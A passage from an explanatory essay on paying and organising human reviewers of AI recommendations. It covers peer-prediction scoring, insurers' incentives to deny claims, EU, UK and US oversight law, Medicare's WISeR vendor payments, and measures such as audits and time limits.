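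Hurricane forecasters also do things that an average error doesn't capture. Models can shift a predicted track back and forth every few hours, and forecasters smooth out these jumps because officials use the forecasts to plan evacuations. Local 10 reports that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this. DeepMind had the lowest errors for Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, but its early forecasts jumped much more than the official ones. Forecasters paid only to beat DeepMind's error would have reason to stop smoothing. In 2025 the official forecasts were also better than the models at predicting when a storm would suddenly strengthen. Sudden strengthening is rare, so it barely affects an average error, but it matters a great deal to people on the coast.

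A person can also add useful information even when their own forecast is less accurate than the AI's. Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, trained models to predict hurricane winds a day ahead from 13 measurements. Adding the text of the forecasters' written discussions reduced the average error by 10%, from 9.89 to 8.90 knots. Some of this gain may not come from human judgment, because forecasters publish the discussions at least three hours after the time of the other data and also draw on computer models. Still, the method suggests that an employer could test a reviewer better by measuring how much their report improves a prediction that combines it with the AI's output than by comparing the reviewer's accuracy with the AI's.

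These comparisons measure what people add, but none tests whether paying for it would make them add more. Fildes and colleagues cite an experiment that gives some reason to doubt it, in which people kept making harmful adjustments even though a display showed them that these were costing them money (Lim and O'Connor, 1995). But sales figures arrive within weeks and hurricanes within days, so a bonus for forecasters would avoid the long delays that weakened loan officers' incentives.

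### When nobody can check the answer

All these schemes need an outcome, but some questions, such as whether an operation was medically necessary, may never have one. The employer can still compare one reviewer's opinion with another's.

The obvious method, paying reviewers whenever they agree, punishes unusual opinions. Suppose 95% of operations are necessary, and reviewers who read the file each reach the right conclusion 90% of the time, independently of one another. A reviewer who concludes that an operation is unnecessary should expect a colleague to agree only 36% of the time, and so is more likely to earn the bonus by saying "necessary".

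*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) solved this with peer prediction. The employer turns each report into a forecast of what another reviewer will say, and pays according to the forecast's quadratic score. In the example, a report of "unnecessary" becomes a forecast of a 36% chance that the colleague will also say "unnecessary", while a report of "necessary" lowers that forecast to 10%. A reviewer who thinks the operation unnecessary expects 0.77 for saying so and 0.71 for saying "necessary". The difference is again the squared gap between the two forecasts. The employer can also raise the payments until reading the file is worth the effort.

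Reviewers do best by being honest only if the other reviewers are honest too, which makes honesty a Nash equilibrium. Always saying "necessary" is another, because if everyone does it, nobody gains by doing anything else. The employer also has to know the probabilities to calculate the forecasts.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed a method that rewards minority opinions more directly. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Answers that are more common than people predicted score highly. If 30% of reviewers call an operation unnecessary when the group predicted 20%, that answer scores well although most reviewers rejected it. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think, and so expecting it to be more common than the group predicts.

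The truth serum has had some success in surveys. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes studies that showed people brand names and scientific terms, a third of them invented, and asked which they recognised. The scoring heavily penalised claims to know the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. But recognising a name takes no work, so these studies provide little evidence about whether the method would get a reviewer to read a long file.

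### What a shared AI does to these methods

Peer prediction assumes that two people can most easily give matching answers by looking at the same case. With an AI, both can copy its answer instead and agree every time. In the example, two honest reviewers would average a score of about 0.89. If both copied an AI that called 5% of operations unnecessary, they would average about 0.97 without opening a file. The truth serum also fails, because if everyone gives the AI's answer and predicts that everyone else will, the actual and predicted shares match, and the scores can't be used to tell who did any work.

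*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving data labelers credit only for agreement with each other that an AI's answers can't explain. The employer gets answers from an AI and takes two questions on which the AI gave the same answer. It then measures how often two workers agree on the same question, and subtracts how often one worker's answer to the first question matches the other's answer to the second.

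Two reviewers' score is how often they agree on the same claim minus how often their answers to different claims match. In this example, an AI recommends paying 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Two reviewers who copy the AI agree 100% of the time on both measures, so they score zero. If two reviewers instead work independently, and each catches 80% of the errors and wrongly refuses 2% of the valid claims, they agree on 94.7% of claims, while their answers to different claims match 88.9% of the time. They score 5.8 percentage points because they tend to refuse the same claims. A reviewer who copies the AI still scores zero when paired with one who works independently.

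Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real labels by replacing some of the workers with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured how often a score ranked a real worker above a cheat, where 50% would be no better than chance. When the task was choosing the better of two AI responses, the rate was 85% for their method and 70% for the best alternatives. When the task was labeling toxic comments, the figures were 91% and 89%.

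The repair works best if the employer uses the same AI as the workers. That is easy when reviewers copy the recommendation on their screens, but harder when they consult a chatbot of their own. Even two sets of answers from the same model had similarities that a third set didn't fully explain. The method also can't reliably stop people who do the work and then blend their answer with the AI's. Some real workers scored below the average cheat, so a low score is a reason to check someone's work but doesn't prove copying. Today's AI models, which are far stronger than those in the test, may also imitate the pattern of human answers more closely.

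Paying for improvement is also harder when AI errors are rare. If the AI were wrong on 1% of the claims it recommended paying instead of 5%, the two careful reviewers' score would fall from 5.8 points to 1.2. The employer would have to pay almost five times as much per point to give them the same incentive to work.

Comparing reviewers with each other can also discourage them from using the most valuable kind of private information. Suppose one reviewer calls the clinic and learns that a crucial letter never reached the file, while the second reads only the file. The first now has the better answer and good reason to expect the second to disagree. Under any of these comparisons, the first may earn more by ignoring what the call revealed. An employer that wants such calls has to compare reviewers who both had the chance to make them, or have someone find out why reviewers disagreed.

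## Whether employers want independent judgment, and what law can require

All the schemes described so far depend on the employer wanting someone to find the AI's errors. Zara did, because it lost revenue whenever its managers set a poor sale price. But some employers profit from certain errors, and others need a person in the process for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, so neither group has much reason to adopt a bonus that rewards good judgment.

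### Who gains from an error

Suppose an AI wrongly recommends refusing a $1,000 claim. If the reviewer accepts the recommendation, the insurer keeps the money unless the patient appeals. Patients on HealthCare.gov plans appeal fewer than 1% of refusals. At that rate, the insurer would keep more than $990 on average even if every appeal succeeded. If the AI instead wrongly recommends paying a $1,000 claim, accepting costs the insurer the full $1,000. An insurer that considered only this money would reward reviewers for catching wrong payments and give them no reason to look for wrong refusals.

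Denying care can also cost an insurer money. Patients may switch insurers, regulators may impose fines, and a patient who goes home too early may need an expensive return to hospital. Still, the US health department's inspector general has warned about the incentive in Medicare Advantage, where insurers receive a fixed monthly sum for each member and so may profit from denying care, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. The clinicians who review these denials work for the insurer and usually don't examine the patient. The incentive doesn't prove that an insurer wanted any particular error.

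In other businesses, wrong approvals are the profitable mistakes. A lender that sells its loans to investors, for example, may earn its fee whether or not the borrower repays.

An employer may also want a person present mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls someone who answers for the failures of a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An employer with this motive needs a name on each decision but has no reason to want the reviewer to read the file, since that slows the work.

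Outsiders can rarely prove which motive an employer has, but its performance measures offer a clue. An employer that wants good judgment should care about mistakes in both directions, and naviHealth's target counted only stays that ran too long. Still, a bad measure may be a mistake. The insurance company in Kerr's example taught its staff to pay doubtful claims, even though this cost the company money.

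### A right to override that changes little

The right to override the AI at any time may give a reviewer little control in practice, although employers often cite that right in response to such doubts. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

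In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and both probabilities rise with effort. Picking a project blindly is too risky, so a boss who has learned nothing approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes. The boss therefore makes the real choice with probability E and the subordinate with probability (1 − E)e, although the boss signs off either way. Overload and urgency leave the boss less informed, which shifts real authority to the subordinate.

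A reviewer is in the position of the boss, and the AI is in the position of a subordinate who always has a proposal. Under the earlier quota of 200 cases a day, the reviewer had time to check about 31. The reviewer could override the AI in any of the 200, but the AI's proposals effectively determined the outcome of the other 169 because the reviewer had no time to check them.

In the model, approving a proposal without studying it still works well when the boss and the subordinate mostly want the same thing. Likewise, a reviewer can rely on an accurate AI built to apply the policy fairly, but not on one tuned to save money.

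The employer can weaken the right further by making overrides unpleasant. Suppose the reviewer has time to check 16% of cases, notices 80% of the errors in them, and acts on only half of those because overrides bring trouble. The reviewer then corrects about 6% of the AI's errors, despite having the right to correct all of them. A law that only grants the right to override wouldn't raise any of these percentages; it would also have to address workload, training and reprisals.

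### What the rules cover

Most current rules require a capable person to take part. Few touch the incentives that person faces.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What they require of the person | Pay or targets | Workload | Reprisals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Apply from December 2027 or later | Competence, training, authority and support | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only for reporting breaches |
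| EU data protection | In force | Authority and competence to change the decision | No | No | No |
| UK data protection | In force | Meaningful involvement | No | No | In guidance |
| Medicare Advantage limits on algorithms | In force | Relevant expertise, for refusals | No | No | No |
| US rules on private health plans' claims | In force | Impartiality | Yes | No | Partly |
| California health plan law | In force | A clinical licence, for refusals | Yes | No | No |

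The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under *Article 14* in the European Commission's edition, the supplier must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

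The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. But it also preserves employers' freedom to organise their own resources. A lawyer could argue that a reviewer with one minute per case lacks "support", or that one who faces discipline for overriding the AI lacks "authority". The Commission could settle the point in its guidance on users' obligations, which *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists among several documents planned for 2026.

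*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of duties. It argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and working context as causes of automation bias. It also argues that courts would struggle to enforce the awareness requirement. A supplier that puts a warning about overreliance on the screen can't change a quota that makes the warning useless.

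Neither article applies yet to most employers. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old system for years without having to comply.

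European data-protection law already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. This gives employers a reason to add a person, because a decision with real human involvement falls outside the restriction. Regulators anticipated this, and their 2018 guidelines require the involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

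The EU's highest court went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court considered who effectively controlled the decision, which Aghion and Tirole call real authority, rather than who signed the refusal.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions but requires safeguards, such as the right to contest them. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, comes closest to addressing incentives. In its guidance on AI, it advises employers to make sure reviewers are confident they won't be penalised for overriding the system. It also warns that decisions may count as automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and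 can't show that they genuinely assessed the decisions. But this is guidance, and it doesn't set a caseload or a rule about bonuses.

Since January 2024, US rules have limited how Medicare Advantage insurers use algorithms. Insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, and a professional with relevant expertise must review any refusal. KFF Health News reports that officials planned to enforce the rules through audits, and that penalties could include fines or a freeze on enrolment. UnitedHealthcare said its existing practices were consistent with the new rules. The rules did not address targets like naviHealth's.

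State laws mostly take the same approach. Illinois requires a clinical peer for refusals, and since 2025 California has required a licensed clinician to make any refusal based on medical necessity.

Older rules show that the law can regulate pay. Under the Affordable Care Act's regulations on claims and appeals, most private health plans may not base hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely a person is to support a denial. California's Health and Safety Code bars health plans from paying claims reviewers according to how many claims they deny or how much they cut from a bill. Lawmakers wrote both rules with human reviewers in mind, and neither covers a bonus for agreeing with an AI, because such a bonus doesn't reward denials as such, even if the AI recommends too many of them. A short added clause that bans tying pay or discipline to how often reviewers agree with automated recommendations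 would close this gap.

Such a ban would also protect reviewers whose overrides do harm, and an employer could get around it with a speed quota. A narrower rule could still let employers use agreement rates to choose which files to inspect.

### Does requiring a person do any good?

Ben Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), and argues that many of these requirements make matters worse. Green found that people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and get public approval for this case before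 using the algorithm.

The record of most of the bail judges described earlier supports the first claim, that people can't oversee algorithms. But the claim is too broad, because the best judges, and the child-protection staff in Allegheny County, corrected their algorithms' mistakes by using information the algorithms lacked. Green is still right that an agency should have to show that its own staff can oversee its algorithms.

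Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, share Green's doubts but draw a different conclusion. They write about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and ask a person to approve some of the steps. Users get "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve, and long use of automation erodes the skills they need to check the work. They would keep human overseers but change the job by adding deliberate pauses, rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them work that preserves their expertise. This is a position paper that argues for these measures but does not test them.

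Even a weak requirement can be useful in court. The families' lawsuit can continue because UnitedHealth promised in writing that clinicians would decide. Without any duty to involve a person, the records of how naviHealth paid and disciplined its staff might have been irrelevant. Green's remedy, however, depends on public approval, which would be hard to extend to a private insurer or bank.

### Medicare pays vendors for denials

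The employer's motive is set out in writing in a programme within traditional Medicare, which the US government runs itself. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have had to either get advance approval for services such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators, or wait for a review before Medicare pays. Private technology companies use AI to do the reviews. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) plans to run the programme, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), until the end of 2031.

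CMS has a reasonable case for giving reviewers a stake in saving money. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which encourages unnecessary treatment, and the programme targets services prone to waste and fraud. A reviewer without that stake might approve them all.

Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a vendor that refuses a request can earn 25% of what Medicare typically spends on that service in the area. CMS then deducts an amount for the refusals Medicare was already making before the programme, and adjusts the payment for quality. If the service typically costs Medicare $4,000, the vendor earns up to $1,000 for refusing it and nothing for approving it. Vendors have no other income from the programme, according to the National Law Review.

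A clinician must review every request before the vendor refuses it on medical grounds. If the AI recommends a refusal and the clinician overrides it, the vendor loses up to $1,000. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists five safeguards, but none limits how a vendor may pay or appraise its clinicians. A vendor could give its clinicians a flat salary and complete freedom, or it could pass its own incentive on to them.

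Making a vendor give up its payment for any refusal that is later reversed is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Suppose the vendor earns $1,000 if a refusal stands and spends $50 handling the resubmitted request if the refusal is reversed. Refusing a doubtful request is then profitable if the refusal has more than about a 5% chance of standing, because at 5% the expected payment (5% of $1,000) roughly equals the expected cost (95% of $50).

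The ways to get a denial reversed also have problems. If a doctor resubmits a request, the same vendor decides it, and the vendor loses its payment if it approves. To appeal to Medicare instead, the doctor has to treat the patient first, submit a claim that Medicare will deny, and then contest the denial. If the patient goes without treatment, there is no claim to appeal, and the vendor keeps the payment.

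Audits are a stronger safeguard because they don't depend on anyone complaining. CMS checks whether decisions follow Medicare's criteria and pays less to vendors with poor scores for accuracy and timeliness. Whether this deters unjustified refusals depends on the size of the cut. If a vendor adds 100 unjustified refusals to 1,000 justified ones and all of them stand, its income rises by 10%, so CMS would have to cut its total pay by more than 9% to make the extra refusals unprofitable. CMS can also withhold payment altogether or end the contract, which would cost a vendor far more.

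Another safeguard could give vendors a reason to refuse more requests. Doctors earn an exemption from review if they submit at least ten requests and a vendor approves at least 90% of them. This spares reliable doctors the paperwork, but the vendor may lose the work of reviewing their requests for a year or more. If a doctor submits 100 requests, the vendor can keep that work by refusing 11 instead of 10.

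The American Hospital Association called the arrangement "a perverse incentive to deny care", according to HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff. The hospital association's letter assumed vendors would get 10% to 20% of the savings, less than the 25% in the current guide.

The early results don't settle whether the association was right. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the first six months. Compared with other states, the use of steroid injections fell by about 15% and the use of other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the programme. If the missing treatments were unnecessary, this is the result CMS wanted. But use would also fall if vendors refused useful treatments, doctors gave up asking for approval, or approvals took longer.

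*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm. It is based on about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. Doctors and patients called the programme "horrendous" in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026).

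Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS warned four of the six vendors in the first three months, according to letters in a later release. One vendor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. CMS told another, Virtix Health, that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Two of the vendors blamed a rushed start, which is plausible because a vendor earns nothing from a backlog. The denial patterns are closer to what we would expect from the payment formula, but the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care.

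WISeR is also a poor test of how pay affects reviews, because all six vendors have the same kind of contract. CMS could learn much more by giving randomly chosen vendors a fixed fee per review, or by paying equally for approvals and refusals that an independent audit confirms. Medicare's regular contractors already recover the cost of their reviews regardless of the result, which removes the reward for refusing but gives nobody a reason to review carefully.

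The programme may not last long enough for such a test. According to Hanson, the Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal it, but a House committee had approved a bill that would cut off its funding. The temporary spending law that kept the programme running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Measures other than pay

Employers and regulators can also change how reviewers work. Some of these changes have better evidence behind them than any bonus does, though most of that evidence comes from small experiments.

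Time is the most basic condition for independent judgment. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), people with longer to decide disagreed more often with an AI's wrong predictions, which fits auditors' complaints about tight time budgets. People could easily evade a minimum time per case by leaving files open, so a cap on the number of cases makes more sense. But having time to check doesn't ensure that people will. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study could take as long as they liked, and those with the better AI still hurried.

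More research has examined asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. Together, the three reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's advice and an explanation, but people liked them less. In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to make people defend it. The method therefore suits cases where the AI is often wrong. Employers could also use it on a random sample of cases to see what reviewers think unaided.

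Many employers ask for a written reason only when a reviewer overrides the AI. If writing one takes three minutes, the rule discourages overrides. Requiring a reason for agreement too would remove that disincentive, but at 200 cases a day the writing would take ten hours. The employer could instead ask for reasons on a random tenth of all decisions, chosen after the reviewer has made them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) provide some indirect support for this. In their simulated flying task, people who knew they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer mistakes from following the automation. However, they could not have a chatbot write their justifications, as reviewers now could.

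Auditing a sample of the AI recommendations each reviewer accepted is the most efficient way to find reviewers who never check. In the earlier claims example, the copier matched or beat the checker in about 28% of audits of 100 random decisions. That would fall to about 7% if the expert instead redid 100 acceptances from each reviewer, because about 1% of the checker's acceptances are wrong, compared with 5% of the copier's. The employer would still need to audit some overrides to find people who reject good recommendations.

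This calculation shows only what an audit can detect, not whether it changes behaviour. Audits are also the best measure to use with an employer that profits from errors, provided someone else runs them. A regulator could draw its own sample of approvals and refusals and fine the employer for mistakes of both kinds, which could make the wrong refusal in the $1,000 example expensive. If the regulator checked 2% of refusals, the fine for each wrong one would have to be about $49,500 to cancel a gain of $990. The fine could be lower if the regulator also used the sample to estimate the employer's overall error rate and charged for all the errors it implied.

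Protection for people who object has the least direct evidence. The EU's whistleblower rules cover someone who reports a breach of the AI Act, but a reviewer who overrides 8% of recommendations when the manager would prefer 2% isn't reporting a breach. Aviation offers a partial model. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional safety lapse to a system run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty. The system has received well over a million reports, which is good evidence that people speak up when it is safe, but not that their decisions improve. An employer could similarly promise that no override with a documented reason will count against the reviewer, and let someone outside the reviewer's line of management handle disputes. An employer that only wanted reviewers to sign off on the AI's recommendations could make the same promise, so a regulator would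 have to check what happened to the reviewers who relied on it.
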